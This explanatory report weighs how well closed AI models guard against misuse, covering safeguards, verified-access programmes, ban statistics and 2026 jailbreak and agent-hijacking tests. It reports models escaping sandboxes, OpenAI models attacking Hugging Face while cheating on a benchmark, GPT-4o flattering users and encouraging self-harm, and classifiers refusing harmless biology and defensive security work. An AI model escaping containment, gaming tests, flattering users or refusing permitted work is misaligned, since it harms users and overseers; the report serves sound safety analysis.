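# Do closed AI models protect users and bystanders from misuse?

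## What is a closed AI model, and who can be harmed when one is misused?

A closed AI model runs only on servers its developer controls, so everyone else can use it only through an app, a website or a programming interface. The models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are closed. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, alter and run on their own hardware. Keeping a model closed lets the developer decide who may use it, watch how they use it and cut them off. Companies that sell closed models often defend this control as a protection against misuse, the deliberate use of a model to harm someone. Critics reply that it also gives a few companies a great deal of power, and that outsiders have no good way to tell whether the protection works.

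### Weights and source code

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Anyone with a copy of the weights has most of what that money bought, and can run the model without asking the developer or train it further for a purpose the developer tried to prevent.

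People often call closed models "closed-source", a term from ordinary software, where the source code is the human-readable program. The term fits AI badly because many AI models called "open" don't meet the standard for open-source software, which comes with its code and a licence that lets others use it for nearly anything. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) note in *Beyond the Binary* that such releases often leave out the training data or the full code, so nobody outside the company could rebuild the model from scratch. Meta's Llama models, for example, come with code for running them but not for training them, and their licence is restrictive.

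These omissions hardly matter for misuse. A person who has the weights can do harm without the training data, and a licence is a weak barrier. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes that the licence explicitly prohibited. In practice, the two kinds of model differ in whether the weights are public, so "closed-source" nearly always means closed weights.

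Most of the capable open-weight models are now Chinese. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) lists GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8, which trail the best closed models by months rather than years.

### Degrees of release

Developers have several options between keeping a model to themselves and letting everyone download it. Solaiman (2023) arranged them on a six-level scale in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, and Bengio and colleagues use a similar scale with seven levels. The version below keeps the levels most relevant to misuse.

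| Degree of release | Who can use the model | Example | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal only | The developer's own staff | Flamingo (Google) | Everything, including hiding that the model exists |
| Selected partners | People and organisations that the developer has vetted | Claude Mythos 5.2 (Anthropic) | Check who each user is, monitor use, withdraw the model |
| Public app | Anyone who signs up | Midjourney v7 (Midjourney) | Filter requests, monitor use, ban accounts, withdraw the model |
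| Programming interface | Customers whose own software sends requests to the model | Claude 4 (Anthropic) | The same, though a customer's product may stand between the developer and the person typing |
| Downloadable weights | Anyone with suitable hardware | DeepSeek R1 (DeepSeek) | Publish a better version, while old copies stay in circulation |

A company can use more than one of these at a time. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the general public and limited its sibling, Mythos 5, to vetted users. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that OpenAI has a similar arrangement, in which only vetted security researchers, government partners and corporate partners get its cyber-capable models without restrictions. The later Mythos 5.2 is available to vetted cyberdefenders and life scientists, according to Anthropic's product page, *Claude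 Mythos 5.2*.

Developers can also move a model along the scale over time, which is known as staged release. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model, publishing four sizes over nine months while the company and outside partners studied possible harms. Stability AI, a maker of image generators, planned a quicker staged release for Stable Diffusion in 2022. It first offered the model on its own servers and meant to publish the weights later, but Solaiman records that they leaked after twelve days.

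That leak matters because nobody can reverse the publication of a model's weights. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* reports that in the summer of 2026 Anthropic and the White House disagreed about how serious a security vulnerability was, and the US government responded with export controls that forced the Fable and Mythos models offline for nearly three weeks. No government could have done that to a model people had already downloaded. Sites that host downloads can remove a file, and Bengio and colleagues think this stops many casual wrongdoers, but a determined one will find another copy. A stolen closed model could be worse than an open one, since the thief would have the most capable weights and answer to nobody. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of such a theft as of December 2025.

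Not everyone who can download a model can run it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) stresses that someone has to supply the computing power, and the largest models need far more than a home computer has. Some developers of open-weight models therefore have paying customers too. Moonshot, the Chinese company behind Kimi K3, can go on selling access through its own interface and subscriptions, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Moonshot can monitor and ban users of that service much as Anthropic can, but a banned user with enough hardware can download the weights instead.

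### Control over access, and secrecy

"Closed" can also describe a company that tells the public little about what its models can do, how well its safeguards hold, or what has gone wrong. This meaning is easy to confuse with the first. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) separates the two by calling a model open if its weights are public, and a company transparent if it discloses a good deal about its practices.

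Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored thirteen companies on 100 indicators of transparency. The five companies with open weights did better on average than the eight without, and one of the five, IBM, got 95, the highest score in the index's history. But DeepSeek (32), Meta (31) and Alibaba (26) also publish weights, and all three scored below the mean of 41. The two lowest scorers, xAI and Midjourney, have closed models and got 14 each. The indicators cover training data and environmental impact, among other things, as well as risk, so the totals are only a rough guide to how much a company reveals about misuse.

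Individual models show the gap more clearly. In April 2026 Anthropic published a long *System Card* (2026), a document on a model's abilities and risks, for Claude Mythos Preview. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, recalls that the company had at first judged the model too dangerous to release. Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* highlights two unflattering details from the card. The model escaped from a sandbox (a sealed-off test environment), and Anthropic warned that it probably carried the highest alignment-related risk (risk from a model acting against its makers' intentions) of any model the company had released. By contrast, Meta let anyone download the weights of Llama 4 in 2025, but Stanford HAI found no technical report, and Özcan and colleagues found no public assessment of Meta's newest models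 against the company's own safety framework.

Releasing a model's weights also discloses information about it, because a researcher who has them can test the model without relying on the developer's account. The weights do not show what people do with the model after release, and the developer of an open-weight model may not know, since downloaded copies do not send it usage data. The company that runs a closed model can see every request. Companies that can choose whether to publish it therefore hold much of the best evidence about misuse.

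### Who can come to harm

Misuse affects four groups of people, and a provider (the company that runs a model for others and controls access to it) has a different relationship with each.

Ordinary users want help with work, study or daily life and mean no harm. They depend on the provider to treat them and their data properly. Other users harm themselves, for instance by getting a chatbot to help with self-injury, so they are both misusers and victims. A third group uses the model to harm other people. All three groups have some relationship with the provider, because they opened the app and accepted its terms, and the provider can usually see what they typed.

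Bystanders are people and organisations harmed by someone else's use of a model. Bengio and colleagues report that the use of AI for scams, fraud, blackmail and non-consensual sexual images is well documented, but that systematic data on how common these harms are remain scarce. The woman in such an image may never have used the program that made it, and she may never learn which model it was. She did not choose the product or agree to its terms, and she cannot punish a careless provider by leaving because she was never a customer. Economists call this kind of harm an externality because it falls on someone outside the transaction that caused it.

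Ordinary users choose the provider their safety depends on, but a bystander's safety depends on which model the attacker chooses. An attacker who fails with one model can try another, so strict controls at one company may do a lot for its own customers but little for bystanders if a comparable model is available without those controls.

The controls come in two kinds. A model-level safeguard is one that the developer trains into the weights, such as a tendency to refuse harmful requests. A system-level safeguard is one around the model, such as a filter, account monitoring or a ban, and it works only while the provider runs the model.

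A downloaded model comes with only the first kind, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes as relatively easy to remove.

### The dispute of July 2026

In July 2026, trade policy turned the argument over closed and open models into a public quarrel between companies. On 20 July, the press reported that the Trump administration was reviving a push to ban Chinese models. On 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and other companies published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), asking the US government not to restrict open weights prematurely.

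Much of the letter is about competition and cost, but it also makes an argument about safety. The signatories write that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need comparably capable models to detect and simulate attacks. They argue that open weights let many teams look for and repair flaws, while closed models can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect, and relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. They concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control on release and modified versions are hard to trace.

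Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied three days later in a post on the Anthropic website. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban, and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that banning American businesses from using open-weight models would not stop people planning cyberattacks or biological attacks, since they are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. But he held that open-weight models may carry a higher risk than closed ones, because guardrails and monitoring are very difficult to apply to them and nobody can withdraw them. To address misuse, he proposed mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and said the testing would need to be global to work.

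Amodei accepted the letter's points about access, competition and customers' control, but thought wide access to a capability was at least as likely to help attackers more than defenders. In biology, Amodei's example, a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with common materials, whereas a defence takes years to make and distribute even when things go well. The signatories think wide access helps defenders more. They argue mainly from cybersecurity and the history of open-source software, where defenders can often repair a flaw once they know of it. Both sides could be right about their own examples. Neither text includes measurements, and Amodei wrote that testing should settle the question.

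Part of the letter's case is about secrecy. If closed models' failures go unseen, their developers could publish more or let in outside inspectors while keeping the weights private. Amodei's point about withdrawal concerns access, so disclosure would not answer it.

An incident in the same month supported the signatories' case better than the letter did. During a test, OpenAI models broke out of their sandbox and into the production systems of Hugging Face, the company that runs the main library of open models, while trying to cheat on a benchmark. Nobody had directed the attack, so it was not misuse in the usual sense, but Hugging Face was still a bystander. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that when Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack logs, commercial closed models refused on security grounds, so the company turned to open models that it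 could run itself. The safeguards hindered the victim, though a closed provider could perhaps have avoided this by vetting defenders in advance, which is the purpose of the selected-partner programmes.

Both camps had money at stake. Nvidia sells chips, and demand for them grows as people run more models. Meta and Mistral, another signatory, publish weights themselves. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (2026) observes that none of the first 25 signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. Anthropic sells such access and was preparing to sell shares to the public. In a post quoted in Fierce Network's *China races ahead in open AI*, David Sacks, an investor and former AI adviser to President Trump, accused the leading closed labs of wanting the government "to eliminate their open-source competition". Amodei denied any such aim, but two other measures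 in the reply would also hold back Anthropic's cheapest competitors: tighter controls on chips for China, and action against companies that train their models on a rival's outputs at industrial scale.

Commercial interest does not explain every position. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* named OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as the companies with most to gain from a crackdown. Within days, OpenAI and Google had signed the letter, but Anthropic did not. In late September, Anthropic published a report arguing that GLM-5.3 posed a major cyberattack risk because anyone could download and modify it, according to *Media Monitor*'s (2026) summary of coverage in MIT Technology Review.

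## What can a company do against misuse while it controls access?

A company that hosts its own model can intervene at several points between someone opening an account and that person causing harm. Every safeguard sometimes fails, so providers layer several, and a request that gets past one may still be stopped by the next. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) calls this approach defence in depth.

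Suppose someone wants help making a virus more dangerous. They take the question to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and present it as ordinary research.

### From sign-up to ban

This person first needs an account. Providers choose which countries they serve, and some now ask for identification. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic said on its help page about identity verification that it was introducing checks for a few uses, and that users might see a prompt when they tried to access certain capabilities. Such checks deter people who fear being traced and make it harder for banned users to return. They do little against a false identity or a disguised location, and someone who uses the model through another company's product may never face them.

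The request then goes to the model, which the developer has trained to refuse dangerous requests. Usually, people rate the model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give the kind they prefer. Developers also attack their own models and train them to refuse the requests that got through. The model will usually refuse a blunt request for a deadlier virus, but it may answer a disguised one, because developers struggle to specify the right behaviour precisely enough for every situation. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer a request its safeguards should block. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025, sophisticated attackers with ten attempts still succeeded about half the time.

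Trained refusal can also fail on the company's own servers, because some providers let customers fine-tune a closed model, which means training it a little further on their own examples. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) states that customers can override a model's refusals this way without holding the weights. The document is a joint publication of the safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.AI, the Chinese company that makes the GLM models.

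A company can add filters that are separate from the model's own training. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* describes the ones on Fable 5 as classifiers, small AI systems that flag risky requests. Anthropic writes rules for what to allow and what to block, then trains the classifier on examples that follow them. Requests that touch on work that could serve either medicine or weapons, such as virology or toxicology, go to the less capable Opus 5 instead of Fable 5. A filter on the output can also catch a dangerous answer after a jailbreak has worked on the model. But an attacker can disguise a dangerous question as research, and Anthropic acknowledges that bad actors do this. A filter that judges one exchange at a time may also miss a series of questions that are dangerous only in combination.

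Monitoring across an account's conversations can pick up such a series. In the overview to its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), Anthropic says that it gets leads from automated detection and user reports, and that it acts against whole accounts. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*, which relays reporting by The New York Times, describes a case much like the imagined one. In 2026, Anthropic cut off several users because their activity looked close to bioweapons research. They had got round the company's geographic restrictions and hidden the purpose of their work, so the checks at sign-up had failed, and Anthropic identified them by their later behaviour.

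Anthropic does not know whether those researchers wanted to make a weapon. Human reviewers have the same difficulty judging the intent behind any account that the automated systems flag. They can read more context than a filter processes and dismiss obvious false alarms, but they see only what the user typed. Sometimes they have little to read, because some business customers have agreements that stop the provider from keeping their data.

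If the company decides that an account has broken its rules, it can warn the user, suspend the account or close it. When it finds sexual images of children, it reports them to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American organization that reviews such reports and passes them to law enforcement. Whether a company should also report threats of violence is a harder question. A ban does not stop an attacker from opening an account under another name or switching to another company's model.

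### Repairs, rollbacks and withdrawal

A provider can also change its safeguards after release. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a very broad biology classifier that blocked many harmless questions, sending them to a weaker model instead. The company says in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the alternative was to delay the model by weeks or months. It then rewrote the classifier's rules with help from outside experts, retrained it, and checked that it still caught harmful requests. Park reports on the news site Forkast that the new version, released in August 2026, sent about 85 percent fewer harmless biology questions to the weaker model. A developer that publishes weights cannot start with strict safeguards and loosen them later, because users can remove the filters on the first day.

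When the fault lies in the model itself, a company that controls access can go back to an earlier version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month.

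As a last resort, a provider can withdraw a model altogether, as Anthropic did under the export controls of June 2026. The government had banned access for all non-US users, according to Good Morning America's *Anthropic halts access to powerful AI model* (2026). Withdrawal takes the model away from honest users as well as dangerous ones. The episode also shows that a government can take control of access, for reasons that may differ from the company's.

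| Step | What it can stop | What it misses | After the weights are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity check at sign-up | People in excluded countries, known offenders, people unwilling to identify themselves | False identities, disguised locations | Lost, unless a download site or hosting company runs its own check |
| Trained refusal | Blunt requests | Jailbreaks and well-disguised requests | Comes with the weights, but is cheap to remove |
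| Filters on input and output | Recognisable dangerous topics, including some answers to jailbreaks | Requests that look like ordinary work | Anyone running the model can switch them off |
| Monitoring of an account | Patterns across many conversations | Work spread over several accounts or companies | Lost |
| Human review | False alarms and some ambiguous cases | Intentions that the text does not reveal | Lost |
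| Warning, ban or report | Further use under that account | People who return under another name or change models | Lost |
| Repair of a safeguard | Repeated use of a known weakness | Harm already done | The developer can publish a fix, but nobody has to install it |
| Rollback or withdrawal | Further use of a faulty or dangerous model | Harm already done | Impossible for copies that people already have |

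The last column describes someone who runs a downloaded copy. It does not apply to the customers of a company that hosts an open-weight model, as Moonshot does.

### Fewer refusals for vetted professionals

Requests that both attackers and defenders make are particularly hard to filter. A hospital's security team may ask a model to find a way into the hospital's network, and so may an extortionist. When the wording is identical, a filter must either allow both requests or refuse both. Verified-access programmes try to solve this by checking who is asking. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber* describes the basic arrangement, in which the company vets defenders and its classifiers then refuse their requests less often, but it still restricts requests that could enable real-world harm.

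Anthropic's version has three tiers, described in its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026). The lowest, Defense Access, covers work such as analysing malware and responding to break-ins. Individuals on a paid plan can apply with a government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation must give its legal name, address and registration number. It must also confirm that its staff log in with more than a password and that it replaces its access keys at least every seven days. The rule about keys guards against theft, since a thief would get the same relaxed safeguards as the key's owner. Anthropic aims to decide on these applications within two days.

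Red Team Access is for organisations whose staff attack computer systems, with the owner's permission, to find weaknesses. An in-house team must show that its employer runs a real security programme and that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It must also show evidence of skill, such as professional certificates or a redacted report from an old test. A testing firm can instead point to an accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. Applicants at this level confirm that they run background checks on staff, and Anthropic limits each organisation to 75 users. The highest tier, Specialized Access, covers tests on power grids, flight systems and transfers between banks. It is limited to 25 users, and the US government takes part in the review.

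Approved users still face restrictions. Anthropic forbids extortion, denial-of-service attacks and physical damage, among other things, at every tier, and users may not pass their access on to customers without separate permission. It also keeps most participants' data to look for misuse. Vetted users therefore have more freedom but are watched more closely. This makes sense if monitoring is better than filters at telling attackers from defenders, but Anthropic has not published figures that would settle whether it is.

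OpenAI runs a similar programme called Daybreak Trusted Access, with a Blue tier open to adults and organisations and a Red tier for approved businesses. The company asks about applicants' security work and considers how much they could strengthen cybersecurity more widely. More capable models require more vetting. Blue approval reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but the newer GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards unless the organisation has Red approval. GPT-6 Cyber, a specialist model, requires a further approval. Even after approval, an administrator has to switch on the reduced refusals.

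The two companies' access policies differed more at first. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported in April that only about 40 organisations were getting Anthropic's Mythos Preview, while OpenAI was trying to reach defenders more broadly. By October an independent researcher could apply to Anthropic for a tier that includes Mythos models. Anthropic therefore has to vet far more people, and a two-day review of an individual cannot go as deep as a negotiation with 40 organisations.

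In biology, access depends more on institutions. OpenAI offers its life-sciences model, GPT-Rosalind, to selected organisations, which must work to improve human health, conduct legitimate research and maintain strong security and governance controls, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026). A separate programme, described in OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, gives vetted organisations wider use of the company's ordinary models if they explain who they are and what they plan to do. Anthropic was slower to widen access. In August 2026, it said in *Expanding support for scientists* that the Fable models would keep blocking professional biology and drug development, which left most researchers in those fields with the less capable Opus models.

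These rules favour people at recognised institutions. A researcher complained on OpenAI's forum, in *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, that academics outside the major research centres get blanket refusals, and gave Brazil as an example. Vetting also cannot rule out a qualified person with bad intentions. But the provider then knows whom to hold responsible, which may deter such a person, and investigators have a name if something goes wrong.

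### What the published counts measure

Some providers publish how often they act against users. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, nearly eight times as many as in the previous six months (Anthropic, 2026). The table compares the latest counts with those it published in August 2025 (Anthropic, 2025) and January 2026 (Anthropic, 2026).

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Appeals upheld | Sent to NCMEC |
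|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 613 pieces of content |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 5,005 pieces of content |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 15,079 reports |

The rise in bans does not show that misuse has risen or that the safeguards are getting better, partly because a ban need not involve misuse. In August 2025 Anthropic said it banned accounts for breaching its Usage Policy. Its later pages add breaches of its terms of service and of its rules about which countries it serves. The total could therefore include both someone planning an attack and someone who logged in from an excluded country to write a cover letter. Anthropic does not say how many bans fall under each rule. The total is also not a count of people, since one person can open many accounts.

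Appeals give a rough check on mistaken bans. Anthropic reversed about 3 percent of the bans that users appealed in each half of 2025, and about 11 percent in the first half of 2026. The company may have become less careful as it banned more accounts, or it may have reviewed appeals more generously. Only about one in 29 banned accounts led to an appeal in 2026, and nobody outside the company can tell how many of the others were banned by mistake.

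Reports of child exploitation raise a different problem, because their number depends on how hard a company looks. In mid-2025 Anthropic described only hash matching, which compares an uploaded image with digital fingerprints of known abuse images. It later added classifiers that can recognise new images, but these account for only a small part of the increase. In the first half of 2026, the classifiers produced 2,018 of the reports and hash matching produced 12,614. The rest of the growth could have come from more users, wider scanning or more offending. Anthropic also switched from counting pieces of content to counting reports, so the rows are not exactly comparable.

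OpenAI sent 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026, about eight times Anthropic's total, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*. The companies have different users and products, so the totals don't show whose products are more dangerous or which company is more vigilant. OpenAI also explained in an earlier report that it may file several reports about the same user or image, and that it counts follow-up reports. Bans and appeals can't be compared because OpenAI's transparency page gives no totals for them.

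These reports are still useful because an image that reaches NCMEC can help the police find an offender or a child, even when the user uploaded the image and the model had no part in making it. But to estimate how much harm it prevented, a company would need to know how much misuse it failed to detect and what the people it banned did next. It could better estimate the undetected misuse by having testers secretly misuse the service and counting how many it caught. It could not easily find out what banned people did next, because an attacker who moves to another model no longer appears in its records.

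### What open-weight developers have instead

A developer that publishes weights gives up most of these controls, so it has to do more beforehand. It can filter dangerous material out of the training data. Users can undo a trained refusal, but if the model never learned the material, they have to teach it to the model themselves. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* reports a 2025 experiment with EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and the University of Oxford. Filtering was more than ten times as effective at resisting harmful fine-tuning as defences that developers add after training, and it did not significantly reduce the model's performance on other tasks. Casper and colleagues add that the filtering took less than one percent of the computing power used for training, but also removed many harmless documents.

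The filtered model could still answer questions about biological threats when researchers gave it a textbook or scientific paper containing the answer, so a model that can search the web may find what its training left out. Filtering seems to work better on whole fields of technical knowledge than on simple tendencies such as writing abusive text. It may also work badly in cybersecurity, where attacking and defending a system require much the same knowledge. OpenAI's researchers found one form of filtering ineffective when they tested it on gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues take the mixed results to mean that success depends on the details, which developers seldom publish.

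A second approach is to train the model to resist tampering. The developer tries to make removing a safeguard take almost as much work as training a new model. By 2026 nobody had come close. Inventors of such defences often report that they survive thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning (each step is one small adjustment of the weights). Casper and colleagues found that when other researchers attacked the same kinds of defence, the best lasted only several hundred steps. Tse and colleagues cite work in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples broke leading methods for making a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, because the knowledge had only been hidden. Even several thousand steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, so defences would have to improve enormously before the expense deterred anyone. Finding suitable training examples might be a bigger obstacle,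 but Casper and colleagues think this is uncertain too.

Staged release lets a developer use the controls of a closed model for a while before giving them up. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 this way in August 2026. Vetted security partners tested the model first, other users then got access through Z.AI's servers, and the company published the weights last. Tse and colleagues present this as an example of good practice, though three of the document's contributors are from Z.AI. The stages gave the company time to find problems and change its mind, but it could not control what happened after the weights were published. Within weeks, Anthropic was arguing that the published model posed a major cyberattack risk.

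After publication, a developer can try to trace copies of a model. It can hide a watermark in the weights, and researchers can sometimes work out which original a modified model descends from. This may help investigators identify the model behind an attack or help a licence-holder prove a breach, but it does not identify the person using the model. Current watermarks can become undetectable after common changes such as fine-tuning or compression, and working out the ancestry of every model on Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons.

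Few developers had reported using any of these methods. Casper and colleagues read the documentation for the most downloaded 2025 models from ten leading open-weight developers. Six mentioned filtering or otherwise selecting training data for safety, two of them in no more than three sentences. Only OpenAI, with gpt-oss, reported fine-tuning its model for harmful purposes before release to see how dangerous it could become. None of the ten mentioned tamper-resistant training, staged release or tracing. The companies may have done more than they reported, and GLM-5.3 came later. Developers reported even less about the image and video generators that people commonly use for deepfakes. They mentioned selecting training data for safety for two of these generators, and mentioned none of the other methods for any of them.

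## How much harder are closed models to misuse in tests?

In tests published in 2026, leading closed models refused dangerous requests more often than leading Chinese open-weight models. The size of the gap depended heavily on how the tester worded the request. The open-weight models mostly refused people who stated a criminal purpose, but were far more willing to do similar technical work for people who gave no purpose.

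### Requests with and without a stated purpose

The most detailed government comparison comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US body that tests AI models. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compares that model, which Z.ai released in June, with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, three versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus and several other Chinese models.

CAISI reached the American models over the internet, as a customer would, with all the usual public safeguards in place. It downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own cloud servers without adding any filters. The closed models therefore had both model-level and system-level safeguards, while GLM-5.2 had only what Z.ai had trained into it. The comparison fairly reflects what an attacker would face in each case, but it can't show whether OpenAI and Anthropic are better than Z.ai at training a model to refuse, because their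 filters may account for much of the difference.

The first test consisted of 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, including sabotage, malicious code and ways to evade defences. Each request stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose, because many cybersecurity tasks are equally useful to defenders. CAISI gave each model the requests first without a jailbreak, then with whichever of 30 publicly known jailbreaks worked best on that model. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests both times. The best jailbreak also tended to make its answers less detailed, so an attacker who got an answer might still have learned little from it. The closed models therefore cannot have had a large advantage on these requests.

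The second test went very differently. CAISI gave the models ten tasks that involved writing programs to exploit known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. A model could use up to 300 messages per task, and CAISI recorded how far it got before it refused or a filter stopped it. GLM-5.2 never refused. CAISI concluded that the model's safeguards do not fully prevent help with cyberattacks when nobody mentions a malicious aim.

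A real attacker has no reason to mention one, so the exploit tasks are probably closer to actual misuse than the 30 requests. They also more closely resemble legitimate security work, and a refusal counts as a success on a safeguard test whether it stops a criminal or a hospital's security team.

SaferAI, a non-profit organisation, found an even wider gap. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's tasks in offensive cybersecurity or in biology with both peaceful and harmful uses. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cybersecurity test on it. This is strong evidence that Claude is harder to misuse for such tasks, but a model that refused every question would get the same result. To find out whether a safeguard blocks only harmful requests, testers must also try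 harmless ones, and CAISI's assessment gives no figures for those.

CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found a problem similar to GLM-5.2's in Kimi K3, another Chinese open-weight model. In their tests, Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to build exploits or carry out offensive operations.

In biology, the closed models had a clearer advantage. CAISI asked each model a set of sensitive questions, and GLM-5.2 answered more of them, and in more detail, than the American models did, but it answered fewer than the other Chinese models. Public jailbreaks again often made its answers less detailed. CAISI scored whether a model answered and how much relevant detail it gave, but did not check whether the answer was correct, so the results measure only part of how dangerous the models are. A confident wrong answer would count as a failed safeguard even though it would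 not help anyone make a weapon.

CAISI also tested attacks in which the user is the victim. In agent hijacking, an outsider hides instructions in something like an email or calendar entry, hoping that a model working for the user will follow them. None of the 31 public attacks that CAISI tried worked on GLM-5.2. When an automated system devised new attacks for each model, GLM-5.2 appeared to take more attempts to hijack than the other open-weight models, but fewer than the American closed ones. Public weights matter less here than in the other tests, because the protection benefits users and they have no reason to remove it.

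CAISI has some stake in the results, because it is part of a government whose officials were reviving a push to ban Chinese models, according to press reports that same month. But it published several results that favoured GLM-5.2 and described its set-up in enough detail for others to see what it had compared.

### Anthropic's test of a competitor

Anthropic's report *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, September 2026) found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests. The same techniques did not work against Claude models with their safeguards on.

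Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, breaks these figures down. Vonk is a technology blogger who usually argues for running models on one's own machine. Anthropic tried three techniques on GLM-5.3, testing each 50 times. It could try only one on Claude, because the other two need access that Anthropic does not give its customers.

| Access the technique requires | Success against GLM-5.3 | Result for Claude |
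|---|---|---|
| What any customer has | 64 percent | Claude refused |
| More control than Anthropic's interface allows | 92 percent | Customers cannot try it |
| The weights | 100 percent | Customers cannot try it |

Only the first row compares how the two companies' models respond to the same attack. Even with only 50 tests, the difference is too large to be luck. GLM-5.3's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50 to 76 percent. If Anthropic also ran 50 tests on Claude, where no attack succeeded, Claude's true rate could plausibly be as high as about 6 percent.

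The other two rows show the protection added by controlling access. Attackers cannot use these techniques on Claude at all, however well or badly Anthropic has trained it to refuse, so these rows are not evidence that Claude's refusals are more robust. Controlling access is still a real advantage of a closed model, and it lasts as long as the company keeps the weights from being stolen and does not loosen what its interface allows.

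Anthropic was testing a cheap competitor to its own products, and Claude's clean record in the study covers only the techniques that Anthropic chose. A company has probably already defended its models against attacks that its own staff know about, so a rival looking for weaknesses in Claude might have picked other techniques and done better. Someone had apparently found a weakness that summer, since the dispute that took the Fable and Mythos models offline in June 2026 began with a reported jailbreak. The two sides disagreed about how serious it was, and according to SecureWorld's *Alert*, the administration blamed the company for declining to fix it on the government's terms.

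Fasano and colleagues also write that Z.ai released GLM-5.3 "without meaningful safeguards". Z.ai would dispute that. It held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Baptista and Chen report that the company said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Of these protections, only the training comes with the weights, so Z.ai may guard its own service well and still have released a model that is easy to misuse once downloaded.

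CAISI published an assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, twelve days before Anthropic's study. It called the model "the most cyber-capable open-weight model released to date", though weaker than the best American ones. This supports Anthropic's view that the model is worth worrying about, but the assessment does not check the figures on safeguards. Vonk points out that both CAISI and Anthropic measured the American models' abilities with safeguards switched off. Their comparisons therefore show what the models can do for someone with unrestricted access, which few people have to the American ones.

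The nearest independent check on Anthropic's safeguard figures is therefore CAISI's July work on the older GLM-5.2. In both studies, the model usually refused blunt requests, but its protection failed when the tester tried a different approach. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most malicious requests even with the best of 30 public jailbreaks, and Anthropic found that GLM-5.3, as Z.ai released it, refused more than 90 percent of clearly harmful requests.

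### How long experts need to defeat closed models

AISI has measured how much effort its own specialists need to defeat closed models' safeguards. They look for a universal jailbreak, a method of getting round a model's safety rules that works for many requests. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that the later of two models released six months apart took about 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak for certain kinds of malicious request. The time rose from minutes to several hours, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. AISI still found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested.

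Several hours of a specialist's time is a serious obstacle for someone who is acting on impulse or lacks the skill, but a minor one for a criminal group that expects to make money. The attacker also has to do this work only once, because they can reuse a universal jailbreak for many requests or pass it to others. A 40-fold increase in search time therefore doesn't make each later misuse 40 times harder. After the jailbreak is found, the limit on the damage is how quickly the provider notices it and repairs the safeguard.

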